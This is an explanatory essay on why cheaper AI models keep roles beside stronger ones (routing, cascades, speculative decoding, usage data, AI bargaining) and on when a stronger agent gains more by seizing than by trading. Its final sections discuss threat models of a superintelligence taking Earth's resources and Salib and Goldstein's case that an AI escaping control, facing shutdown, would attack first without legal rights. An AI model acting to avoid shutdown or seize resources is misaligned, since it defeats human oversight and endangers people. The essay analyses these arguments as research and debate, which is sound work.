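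Hong and Page also offered a theorem. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objects that it does little more than restate its assumptions. The theorem assumes that no agent can always find the best solution alone, that all the agents together always can, and that extra copies of an agent add nothing. These assumptions almost immediately imply that a group containing every agent beats any number of copies of the best one. Thompson compares the copies to ten identical algorithms that would all paint the same wall of a house, whereas ten people would divide up the walls.

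Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but disputes the explanation. Groups chosen to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median random group. She attributes the random groups' success to randomness, which often improves search algorithms. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, a reply to her article, rejects most of her criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid, but accepts that randomness is important.

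The model also leaves out the ways a weaker partner can do harm. Its agents move only to higher values, so none can make the group's solution worse, and passing on their results takes no time or effort. Experiments with people have given mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites one study in which diverse groups did better at estimating the number of marbles in a jar, but not at an abstract statistical problem.

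### Mixing language models

Copies of a language model can differ in useful ways because the model usually chooses its words partly at random. Several attempts at the same question can contain different ideas and mistakes.

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) tested a method in which several models answer a question and another model combines their answers. Combining answers from different models consistently gave better results than combining answers from a single model. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, repeated the comparison but used the best model for the single-model answers. They suspect that the earlier researchers had used a weaker one.

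A GPT-4 model compared each method's answers to a set of everyday instructions with a fixed set of reference answers. The best of the six models, working alone, won 53.1% of the comparisons, and the other five won between 25.4% and 43.9%. A mixture of all six won 59.1%, but six answers from the best model, combined in the same way, won 65.7%. Adding the five weaker models therefore improved on a single answer from the best model, but adding five more answers from the best model improved on it more.

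Li and colleagues also used three models that specialised in general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Repeated answers from the best model for each subject beat all 13 mixtures they tried. This approach requires knowing which model to use, as when a company routes easy questions to a cheaper model. When the researchers combined the three subjects into one test that should have favoured mixtures, two mixtures won, by only 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points. In more than 200 further experiments, both quality and variety improved the combined answers, and the best results usually came from high quality and fairly low variety.

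Teams may also look better than single models because they use more compute. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) notes that comparisons with equal compute cast doubt on some reported benefits of teamwork. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave single models and teams the same limit on how much text they could write while reasoning. It tested four models and five ways of organising a team, including debates and step-by-step plans, on questions that require several facts.

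With a limit of 100 *tokens* (words or parts of words), teams that worked through a plan in order answered 36% of questions correctly on average and single models 29%, but 100 tokens were too few for either to reason usefully. With 500 tokens, single models averaged 39% and these teams 38%. At every limit above 100 tokens, a single model was the best or statistically tied for best.

Tran and Kiela attribute this to lost information. An agent's message to another agent can't contain more information about the right answer than the material the first agent had, and it usually contains less. A single model that uses all its material perfectly should therefore do at least as well as a team. Real models can overlook facts in long or confusing material, and a team that sorts through it may then catch up. Each team consisted of copies of the same model, so the test measures the loss from communication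 without any difference in ability.

In *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) paired GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one of two very small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. For mathematics and programming, the strong model outlined a solution and the small one carried it out. For delivery planning, one model proposed routes and the other checked them.

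In 10 of the 12 comparisons, a strong and a small model together did worse than two copies of the small model. With GPT-4o's guidance, for example, Qwen solved 20% of the 50 programming problems, while two copies of Qwen solved 26%. That is a difference of only three problems. The same pattern across most of the comparisons is stronger evidence, though all these models are now old. Wang and colleagues think the small models ignored or misunderstood the strong models' complicated instructions.

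The researchers then had the strong model adjust its guidance to how well the small one seemed to understand, and gave the small model examples of past successes. In mathematics, the mixed pairs' average score rose from 45% to 69%. Some of this gain may come from extra attempts, since the small model could retry until the strong one accepted its answer. The pair that improved most, Claude and Llama, rose from 38% to 78%, still below the 84% that two copies of Claude had scored.

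## Cheaper models beside stronger ones in current AI systems

A weak model that helps a strong one write an answer often makes the answer worse, but it can still save money by handling some requests alone. In December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a coding model whose weights anyone can download. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo completed the tasks in one of Amazon's coding tests about 3.5 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. It passed 65.4% of the tasks, compared with 85.3% for Opus 5.5.

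Opus 5.5 is stronger only in the sense that it solves a larger share of the tasks it attempts. Ergo costs an average of $1.41 per task, and Opus 5.5 costs about $14.10. For every $100, Ergo solves about 46 tasks and Opus 5.5 solves 6. A cheaper model can therefore be more productive per dollar on the tasks it can do, which makes it easier for it to keep a role than for an agent that is less productive per dollar at everything.

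Small models are usually cheap and fast because they have fewer weights. To write each token, a model's chips have to read its weights from memory, and storing and reading fewer weights takes less hardware and less time. Some small models can run on a phone. If each weight takes up half a byte, a model with 8 billion weights needs 4 gigabytes of memory, while one with 400 billion needs 200 gigabytes.

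### Routing

A *router* is a program that sends each request to the cheapest model that seems adequate. Suppose that Opus 5.5 can do every task that Ergo can, and that a perfect router identifies in advance the tasks Ergo can do. It would send 65.4% of tasks to Ergo and the rest to Opus 5.5. This would solve as many tasks as always using Opus 5.5, at an average of $5.80 per task, or 41% of the cost.

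A real router has to estimate how hard a request is before a model has tried it. If it assigned tasks at random, with the same proportion going to Ergo, the cost would still be $5.80, but the two models would solve 72% of the tasks instead of 85%.

The strength of the models people use seems to vary with the kind of task. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. They rated models on an index of benchmark results, on which the best model in late 2025 scored just over 0.7. The models that people used for programming averaged 0.51, and those they used for translation averaged 0.32.

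### Cascades

A *cascade* tries the cheap model first and calls the stronger one only if the first attempt fails. For a coding task, Ergo writes a program and the cascade checks it, for example by running tests. If the program fails, Opus 5.5 does the task from the beginning.

Ergo attempts every task at $1.41 each, and Opus 5.5 then attempts the 34.6% that Ergo fails, at another $14.10 each. If checking Ergo's work is free and perfectly accurate, the average cost per task is $6.29, about 45% of the cost of always using Opus 5.5. That is only 49 cents more than with a perfect router, because Ergo's failed attempts are so cheap. The average time also falls from about 50 minutes to 32, although a task that Ergo fails takes 64 minutes.

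The table shows how the result depends on the check, again supposing that Opus 5.5 can do everything Ergo can.

| Arrangement | Tasks that reach Opus 5.5 | Average cost per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 alone | 100% | $14.10 | 85.3% |
| Ergo first, free and perfect check | 34.6% | $6.29 | 85.3% |
| Ergo first, perfect check costing $8 | 34.6% | $14.29 | 85.3% |
| Ergo first, free check that rejects a third of good attempts | 56.4% | $9.36 | 85.3% |
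| Ergo first, free check that accepts a fifth of bad attempts | 27.7% | $5.31 | 81.3% |
| Ergo alone | 0% | $1.41 | 65.4% |

On average, trying Ergo first saves $9.22 of Opus 5.5's work (65.4% of $14.10), which leaves $7.81 for checking after paying for Ergo. An engineer who costs $60 an hour would use that up in less than eight minutes. If the engineer would have reviewed Opus 5.5's work anyway, the cascade adds a second review only when Ergo fails, so it saves money as long as a review costs less than about $22.60. The Rundown AI likewise advises companies to compare the cost of an accepted result, including retries and human review.

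A check that accepts bad work reduces spending on the expensive model because fewer tasks reach it. Compared with using Opus 5.5 alone, the faulty check in the table saves $8.79 per task but lets through four more failures per hundred tasks. If each of those failures costs more than about $220 to fix, the company would save money by using Opus 5.5 for everything. With no check, the break-even cost per failure is $64.

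The cascade could also do better than the table suggests. If the two models' failures were unrelated, Opus 5.5 would solve 85.3% of the tasks that Ergo failed, and together they would solve about 95% of all tasks. But both models probably tend to fail on the hardest tasks, so the true figure should be lower.

The saving shrinks when the cheap model is less capable or not as cheap. On very long coding tasks, Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo passed 20.5% and Opus 5.5 passed 60.1%. If Ergo again cost a tenth as much as Opus 5.5, trying it first would save only about a tenth of the cost, even if checking its work were free and always accurate.

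The cost ratio also varies between jobs. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the programmer Bien had each model turn a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. Ergo cost 21 to 35 cents and Opus 5.5 cost $1.04, and they took about the same time. Ergo produced 20 verified links and Opus 5.5 produced 32. An automatic check that only tested whether the links worked would have accepted Ergo's list despite the 12 missing links. Bien concluded that the better result was worth the higher price for this job. This was a single run, so another transcript might have given a different result.

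### Speculative decoding

In *speculative decoding*, a small model drafts the next few tokens of an answer and a large one checks them. The large model normally runs once for every token it writes. Much of each run is spent moving data to and from memory, which leaves some of the chips' computing capacity unused. The large model can therefore check several drafted tokens in about the time it takes to write one.

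*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) describes the procedure. The small model drafts a fixed number of tokens, γ. The large model then calculates, in parallel, how likely it would have been to choose each one. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces the rejected token with one of its own. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token.

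The rule for accepting a token keeps the small model from changing the quality of the answer. Suppose the large model would write "dog" 60% of the time and "cat" 40%, while the small model drafts "dog" 80% of the time and "cat" 20%. The large model accepts every "cat" but only three-quarters of the "dogs", and it replaces each rejected "dog" with "cat". The result is "dog" 60% of the time and "cat" 40%, exactly what the large model would produce alone.

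In this example, the large model accepts 80% of the drafted tokens. If α is the acceptance rate and each token has the same independent chance of acceptance, the expected number of tokens per check is

1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

The 1 is the token that the large model always supplies. The next term is α because the first drafted token is kept with probability α. The second is kept only if both it and the first are accepted, so its term is α², and so on.

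| Acceptance rate (α) | 2 drafted tokens | 5 drafted tokens | 10 drafted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 2.44 | 3.69 | 4.57 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 4.69 | 6.86 |

Longer drafts help little when the acceptance rate is low, because the large model discards everything after the first rejected token.

Drafting also takes time. If one run of the small model takes a fraction *c* as long as one run of the large model, the answer arrives faster by a factor of

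(1 − α^(γ+1)) / [(1 − α)(γc + 1)]

With an acceptance rate of 0.8, five drafted tokens and a *c* of 0.05, the speed-up is 3.69 divided by 1.25, or about 2.95. In experiments, Leviathan and colleagues made a model of 11 billion weights run two to three times as fast as a standard version. Acceptance rates in those tests ranged from 0.53 to 0.82, according to *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (2026), which applies the method to a shopping assistant.

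Speculative decoding saves time but requires more calculation. With an acceptance rate of 80% and five drafted tokens, the large model performs 1.63 times as many arithmetic operations as it would alone, because it also processes tokens that it then rejects. The method therefore works best when the chips have spare capacity. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that, at the same cost per token and with 80% acceptance, it would increase the output of a model with 70 billion weights by 66% and double that of one with 405 billion. *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025) reports that the speed-up also varies with the text and is consistently larger where the small model predicts the large one well.

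The drafter can be far weaker than the large model. Leviathan and colleagues usually got the best results from drafters about a hundred times smaller than the large model. They also replaced the small model with a table that guesses each token from the one before. In English-to-German translation, the large model accepted about a fifth of the table's guesses, enough to raise the speed by 25%.

The arrangement resembles the trade in designs and checks, except that the stronger agent does the checking. The large model could check several tokens in the time it takes to write one. The small model gives up less by writing, and its mistakes delay the output without making it worse.

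However, the drafter's job is to imitate one particular model, and that model's owner is well placed to build a better imitator. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) studies a system whose drafter exists only to imitate the larger model. Specialized drafters like this could replace general-purpose small models in this role, even if large models still need drafters.

### What buyers choose

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. It classed open models, whose weights anyone can download, as small (fewer than 15 billion weights), medium (up to 70 billion) or large (more than 70 billion). During the year to November 2025, small models' share of open-model use fell while the shares of medium and large models rose, although developers kept releasing new small models.

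People often run small models on their own machines, and OpenRouter doesn't record that use. Aubakirova and colleagues accept that total use of small models may even have grown. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a blog post from Mozilla.ai, also questions the apparent decline.

A low price was not enough to attract users. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 15 cents per million tokens and got about two-thirds as much use as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cost 13 times as much. Qwen 2 7B, a small open model, cost 5 cents but got less than one five-thousandth as much use as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

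Across all the models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. This comparison understates how much buyers care about price, because the expensive models were often better. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that sold access to the same open model. In that comparison, a 10% lower price was associated with about 11% more use, though some of the increase came from buyers switching between sellers.

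Most use still goes to models weaker than the best ones. In December 2025, about 90% of OpenRouter's tokens came from models that scored roughly 0.6 or less on the index, while the best scored over 0.7. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar scores, but they handled only about a quarter of the tokens. Buyers of closed models may have been paying for qualities that the index doesn't measure, such as reliability or customer support.

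The variety on OpenRouter seems to come largely from different customers choosing different models, and these figures do not show that companies commonly combine models in routers or cascades. Demirer and colleagues also examined business customers of Microsoft's Azure service. In a typical month, more than half used only one model, and most of the others relied on a single model for over 90% of their use. The Azure data ended in June 2025 and covered a limited range of models, mostly from OpenAI.

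More recent sources support the same conclusion about prices but give less information about shares. Taylor (2026), in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, reproduces the summary of an updated version of the study, which still finds that open models cost about 90% less and that no model dominates across uses. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Werner Vogels, Amazon's technology chief, saw companies moving to cheaper open models because of their AI bills. Amazon sells access to such models, so Vogels had a commercial interest in saying this. But companies did face high bills; Uber, for example, said it had spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months. Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, describes Ergo as part of a race to offer businesses far cheaper AI.

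### Different leaders on different tests

Cheaper models also keep some users because the most expensive ones are not best at everything. Amazon compared 13 models on 12 tests of programming, science and office work. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored highest on five tests, its Fable 5.2 scored highest on another five, and the two tied for first on one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from China, scored highest on the remaining test, a set of software tasks called DeepSWE.

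Ergo did not come first on any of the 12 tests, but it scored higher than Opus 5.5 on two, DeepSWE and a test of office automation. It also scored higher than Fable 5.2 on a broader test of professional work. Some of these leads are only a point or two and might disappear if someone repeated the tests. On the harder science tasks, Ergo scored 21.3%, compared with 61.2% for Opus 5.5 and 70.2% for Fable 5.2.

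Nemotron 3 Ultra, another open model, scored below Ergo on every test. To keep a role, such a model needs a lower price, a higher speed or some other advantage that the tests do not measure.

### Small models inside agents

An AI system working through a long job makes many separate calls to a language model, and a lot of them are simple, such as picking out a date from an email or putting an instruction into the format a program expects. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak and colleagues argue that small models should handle most such calls. They estimate that running a model with 7 billion weights costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

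"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" suggests that a company record the calls its system makes to language models, group them into recurring tasks and train a small model for each task. The paper estimates that small models could take over about 40%, 60% and 70% of the calls in three open-source systems. These estimates are judgements based on the kinds of calls involved, and the paper did not measure how well the systems would work with the smaller models. Developers also use cheaper models to monitor the work of more capable ones.

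The first argument against using cheaper models is the weak-link problem from Kremer's O-ring model. If a job has 20 steps and all must be right, a model that gets 99% of steps right completes 82% of jobs, while one that gets 95% right completes only 36%. A small loss of accuracy can therefore cancel a large saving in price, unless something checks each step.

Training also has a fixed cost. Suppose a specialised small model saves one cent per call but costs $10,000 to train and test. It pays for itself only after a million calls, and by then the company might be able to buy a cheap general model that does the same work.

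### One cheap model after another

Falling prices make it hard for any particular model to keep its place. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, reports that the cost of GPT-4-level performance fell by about 90% in the first 16 months after OpenAI's GPT-4 came to market. Most of the fall came from newer models that could do the same work for less. Demirer and colleagues found that developers of closed models rarely cut the price of an existing model.

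Ergo could lose its role in the same way. Even when checking its work is free, trying Ergo first saves no money if a model as good as Opus 5.5 costs less than $2.16 per task, which is 85% less than Opus 5.5 costs now. If prices fall as fast as they did for GPT-4's level of performance, such a model will appear in about 13 months. Ergo's price could fall too, but another cheap model might still replace it.

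Other cheap models already limit how much companies would pay for Ergo. If Opus 5.5 were the only alternative, a company that could check results at no cost could pay up to $9.22 for each attempt by Ergo. But Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 58.6% of the same tasks at $1.58 each, and the company could use it for the first attempt instead, so Ergo is worth at most about $2.54 per attempt.

The leading developers can also make the cheaper models themselves through *distillation*, which means training a small model to imitate a large model's answers to a great many questions. This copies some of the large model's skills into a model that costs less to run. Other companies can do the same if they can collect enough of the large model's answers. The method that Belcak and colleagues propose can also involve distillation, since a company may train its small models on answers it has recorded from a large one.

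Google sells its Gemini models in a cheaper, faster Flash version and a more capable Pro version. Researchers at the Toulouse School of Economics predict that sellers of premium models will respond to cheap open models by lowering prices for customers in the middle of the market. An independent developer of small models may therefore have to compete with small models that a leading developer has distilled from its best system.

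Individual models have gained and lost popularity quickly. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens, but none of them existed in February. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the most popular models early that year, had almost no use by the end of it. New models often replace older ones from the same developer. Anthropic's new Sonnet models, for example, mainly took use from earlier Sonnets. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* also reports that new models rarely take much use from other developers' models.

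Cheap models have kept their role even as newer models have replaced the ones that filled it. In Amazon's main coding test, Ergo passed more tasks than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, two of the leading closed models of the previous generation. A model can now be far better than last year's best and still be the cheap alternative, because the best models have also improved.

A developer could remove the weaker model's role by building one model that handles hard requests but uses little compute on easy ones. Leviathan and colleagues mention earlier methods that let a large model use less compute on the easier parts of its work. These methods usually required developers to redesign and retrain the model, whereas a company can add a small drafter to an existing model without changing it.

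## Bargaining power and force

Two agents can both gain from a trade and still disagree about the price. The weaker agent's share of the gains depends on how well each could do without a deal and on how skilfully each bargains. A stronger agent may also be able to take what the weaker one has instead of paying for it.

### What each side could get without a deal

An agent's *outside option* is what it gets if it makes no deal. In the example of designs and checks, the weaker agent will not check for less than the 1 design an hour it can make alone, and the stronger agent will give at most 4. They bargain over the 3 designs an hour between those limits.

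The weaker agent's hourly income is

income = b + s(m − b)

where b is its outside option, m is the most the other side will pay, and s is the share of the gain that it secures by bargaining. If both agents bargain equally well, s is a half and the weaker agent earns 2½ designs. The table shows how its income changes with the alternatives each side has.

| Change | b | m | Weaker agent's hourly income |
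|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 2½ designs |
| Another buyer offers the weaker agent 2 designs an hour | 2 | 4 | 3 designs |
| Another checker offers the stronger agent the same work for 2 designs | 1 | 2 | 1½ designs |
| The weaker agent loses the tools it needs to make designs | 0 | 4 | 2 designs |

In the last row, the weaker agent's checks are as good and as useful as before. It earns less only because it has nothing to fall back on. A fungus that reduces a plant's own ability to take up phosphorus gains in the same way, by leaving the plant with less to fall back on.

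Outside options also matter to paper wasps, whose subordinate females gather food for a dominant female in return for a place in the group. Grinsted and Field (2017) found in *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps* that subordinates foraged less when given more nesting sites and partners to choose from.

### AI models that bargain for people

In December 2025, Anthropic had AI models buy and sell its employees' belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that 69 employees told the company's model Claude what they wanted to sell or buy and at what prices. Each employee had $100 to spend. Their AI agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without asking anyone for approval.

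The researchers ran four versions of the market in parallel. Employees exchanged goods in only one, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In that version and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the remaining two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are large differences compared with the median price of $12. In one case, a broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each, and the average participant in the real market took part in only about five.

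People hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The survey had shown them the results of all four markets, so they could compare them.

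The participants were volunteers dealing with colleagues, and strangers might bargain harder. Anthropic also warns that the price estimates cover only completed deals, so they may overstate Opus's bargaining skill if it was also better at finding good opportunities. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly change its prices.

Earlier simulations found larger differences between sellers than between buyers. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over cars, electronics and homes, using real retail prices. When the strong model DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%. The discount fell to 3.0% when the much weaker GPT-3.5 was the buyer and rose to 17.4% when GPT-3.5 was the seller. On average, three weaker models received 9.5% less than DeepSeek-R1 as sellers and paid roughly 2% more as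 buyers.

Some weak models made deals that were worse than no deal. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, often bought things its user could not afford or sold them below cost. Some buyers also revealed their budgets (m in the formula), and sellers then asked for prices close to those budgets, even when these were above the retail price. Trade benefits both sides only if each can recognise a bad offer, and a person who delegates the bargaining relies on a model to do that.

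All these models are now old, and more recent evidence suggests that general ability does not reliably predict who gets the better deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, simulated bargaining between buyers and suppliers, and found that a model's developer was a more reliable predictor than its capability rank of which side would gain. The most important factor was how patient the researchers told each agent to be, which accounted for 90% of the variation they could explain. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but took about three rounds where an ideal bargainer would need 1.25, and the delay used up between a fifth and a third of the possible gains.

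Language models can also fail to use a good outside option. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models conceded more when their alternative to a deal was strong and less when it was weak, the opposite of what a sensible bargainer would do. A weaker party might benefit from such mistakes, though probably only until developers correct them.

### When taking pays better than trading

In all these experiments, an agent that refused an offer kept its goods. The theorem of comparative advantage has a similar premise. It shows that two agents can do at least as well by trading as by leaving each other alone, but the stronger one might do better still by taking the other's resources. Seizure pays when

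R − C > T

R is what the weaker agent's resources are worth to the stronger one. C is the cost of the conflict, including any damage to those resources and the risk of losing. T is the value of the future gains from trade that the seizure would end.

Suppose the weaker agent owns the acre where it grows its food, and would starve without it. It sells the stronger agent 4,000 checks a year at one design each. Each check saves the stronger agent 2 designs, so after paying for the checks, the stronger agent gains 4,000 designs a year. At an interest rate of 5%, that income is worth 4,000 ÷ 0.05 = 80,000 designs today if it continues forever.

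The stronger agent could instead use the acre for another copy of itself, which would produce 96,000 designs a year before subtracting the cost of its equipment.

| Yearly cost of the copy's equipment | Yearly profit from the acre | What the acre is worth today (R) | Conflict cost needed to prevent seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95,000 designs | 1,000 designs | 20,000 designs | None |
| 92,000 designs | 4,000 designs | 80,000 designs | None |
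| 88,000 designs | 8,000 designs | 160,000 designs | 80,000 designs |
| 80,000 designs | 16,000 designs | 320,000 designs | 240,000 designs |

Owning the acre protects the weaker agent from rising rents, but as the land becomes more valuable, the stronger agent has more reason to take it. The stronger agent could avoid a conflict by buying the acre, but it would have to pay for something it could otherwise take, and the weaker agent would sell only if it could get food elsewhere.

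A higher price for checks makes the weaker agent less safe. At 2 designs per check, the stronger agent gains nothing from the trade, so T is zero and only the cost of conflict protects the acre. At half a design per check, the lowest price the weaker agent can accept without losing by trading, T would be 120,000 designs. A conflict cost of 40,000 designs would then be enough to prevent seizure in the third row.

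Patience in the stronger agent does not always help either, because a patient agent cares more about its future use of the land as well as about future trade. If it discounts the future at 1% a year instead of 5%, the trade in the third row is worth 400,000 designs and the acre 800,000. To be deterred from seizing the land, the agent would then have to lose 400,000 designs in the conflict, five times as much as before.

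### Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that trade would not protect people from a *superintelligence*, an AI system far more capable than all of humanity. He is responding to the claim that such a system would leave Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of other resources.

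Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would reduce the energy it collected by that share. The French billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same share of that is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a particular stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will, and a superintelligence might likewise not leave the gap.

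The stranger might try to earn the money by selling Arnault a cookie. Even if the cookie were worth more than $77 to Arnault, he would not pay that much if he could buy the same cookie for less elsewhere. Likewise, a superintelligence would pay people no more than what it would cost to replace them.

Supporting people would also have to be the system's best use of the sunlight, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if it were. In terms of the seizure condition, he expects R to be larger than T, and C to hardly matter because a superintelligence would defeat people so easily.

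One possible reply is that an AI system might be satisfied with a modest amount of energy. Yudkowsky expects companies to build systems that are not, because companies make more money from systems that keep working at hard problems. If a company's AI escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the system does not care about people. If it did, keeping everyone alive would take almost none of its resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The argument is strong against relying on trade alone, but it does not establish what goals an AI system will have. Yudkowsky argues separately that developers do not know how to make a superintelligence care.

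### Europeans and Native Americans

Yudkowsky also points to the European settlement of North America, where comparative advantage did not ensure that Europeans would do best by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land. Some people object to this comparison because the two sides traded a great deal.

European merchants bought furs and deerskins from Native American hunters on a large scale for more than two centuries. For a time, Massachusetts accepted wampum, shell beads made by Native people, as legal money. In northern Canada, where few Europeans wanted to farm, the Hudson's Bay Company depended on Native trappers for generations. Colonists and governments also paid for much of the land they acquired, though Native sellers often accepted the price under threat or because they were deceived.

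The Cherokee traded with colonists, and later the United States seized their land. In the early 1700s, they sold large numbers of deerskins to merchants from South Carolina. By the 1820s that trade had shrunk, cotton had made land in the South more valuable, and settlers greatly outnumbered the Cherokee. Prospectors found gold on Cherokee land in Georgia at the end of the decade. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830. Two years later, the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the federal government still sent soldiers to drive the Cherokee west in 1838, and thousands died.

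This fits the seizure condition well, since the land had become more valuable, the trade less valuable and conflict less burdensome. But even before then, trade had not reliably kept the peace. The Cherokee and the British colonists fought a war between 1758 and 1761, while the deerskin trade was still important to both.

The history supports Yudkowsky's claim that profitable trade can end in seizure, but it doesn't show that seizure always follows from a large difference in power. It is also only a rough guide to AI, because Europeans were not better at everything and often relied on Native people's skills and knowledge of the country. Epidemics that neither side could control also killed a large part of the Native population.

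### Whether legal rights could make trade last

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law could make trade more attractive than conflict. They focus mainly on AI systems that have about human-level ability, pursue their own goals and might escape human control.

Under current law, a company would own such a system and could switch it off or change its goals, so the system would have a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein describe the situation with a simple game that uses illustrative numbers.

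| | People attack | People do not attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI gets 5,000, people get 0 |
| AI does not attack | AI gets 0, people get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. A contract not to attack would not help, because the winner would leave nobody able to enforce it.

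Small contracts are easier to enforce. An AI system might agree to design a vaccine in return for compute, for example, and a court could order either side to pay damages for breaking the contract. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

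This calculation values an exchange in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. But if each exchange were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, so attacking would be worth more. Trade is worth more than attacking only if the discount is less than 0.06% per exchange. That limit is about 20% a year for daily exchanges, which seems plausible, but only about 3% a year for weekly ones.

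The payoff of 5,000 must also include everything the winner could later do with the seized resources. If those resources keep producing income, as the acre does, a more patient agent can have more reason to attack.

The proposal is stronger when conflict is destructive. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40% of the original total on average. Both would then prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than 40%. Salib and Goldstein add that attacking is less attractive because a losing side might destroy its own resources, as retreating armies burn crops.

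However, the threat of war also affects how the two sides divide resources in peacetime. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning the same war, it could expect 76% of the resources and people could expect 4%. Peace would still be better for both, but only if the AI got at least 76%, because its outside option is now what it could expect to take by force.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. According to one review of research on trade and war, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. These results make the proposal more credible for AI systems of roughly human ability, but the groups involved were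 far more evenly matched than people and a superintelligence would be.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail if an AI system could defeat people with almost no loss to itself, or if, as Smith also fears, it were short of energy. They hope a very capable system would solve the energy shortage, perhaps by developing fusion power, and then be limited by computer chips instead. They also recommend against giving AI systems a right to copy or improve themselves freely, because a sudden gain in power could make attacking worthwhile.

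Even if trade would be better for both sides, each might attack because it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights could signal that people intend to cooperate.

The decision to seize also depends on who gets the proceeds. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which kept the property it took from merchants of formerly Jewish families and used it to find more victims. Portugal as a whole lost trade, because foreign merchants could not recover their loans if the Inquisition imprisoned a borrower, and so became reluctant to do business there.

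### Why markets are less violent than ecosystems

*Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) asks whether a system of interacting programs should resemble an ecosystem or a market. It concludes that the two differ mainly in their rules about force.

An animal can get food by overpowering another, so predators evolve better weapons and their prey evolve better defences. Miller and Drexler call the successful strategy "teeth and armor". Organisms put a great deal of effort into the contest itself. Even trees grow tall trunks mainly to keep their neighbours from shading them, though they could all get the same light by staying close to the ground.

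In an ideal market, nobody can take another's property, so an agent has to offer something in return for what it wants. Fraud is still possible, and the successful strategy is to be "productive and wary", making things others want and checking what they offer. Companies can still put each other out of business, but they do so by offering customers a better deal.

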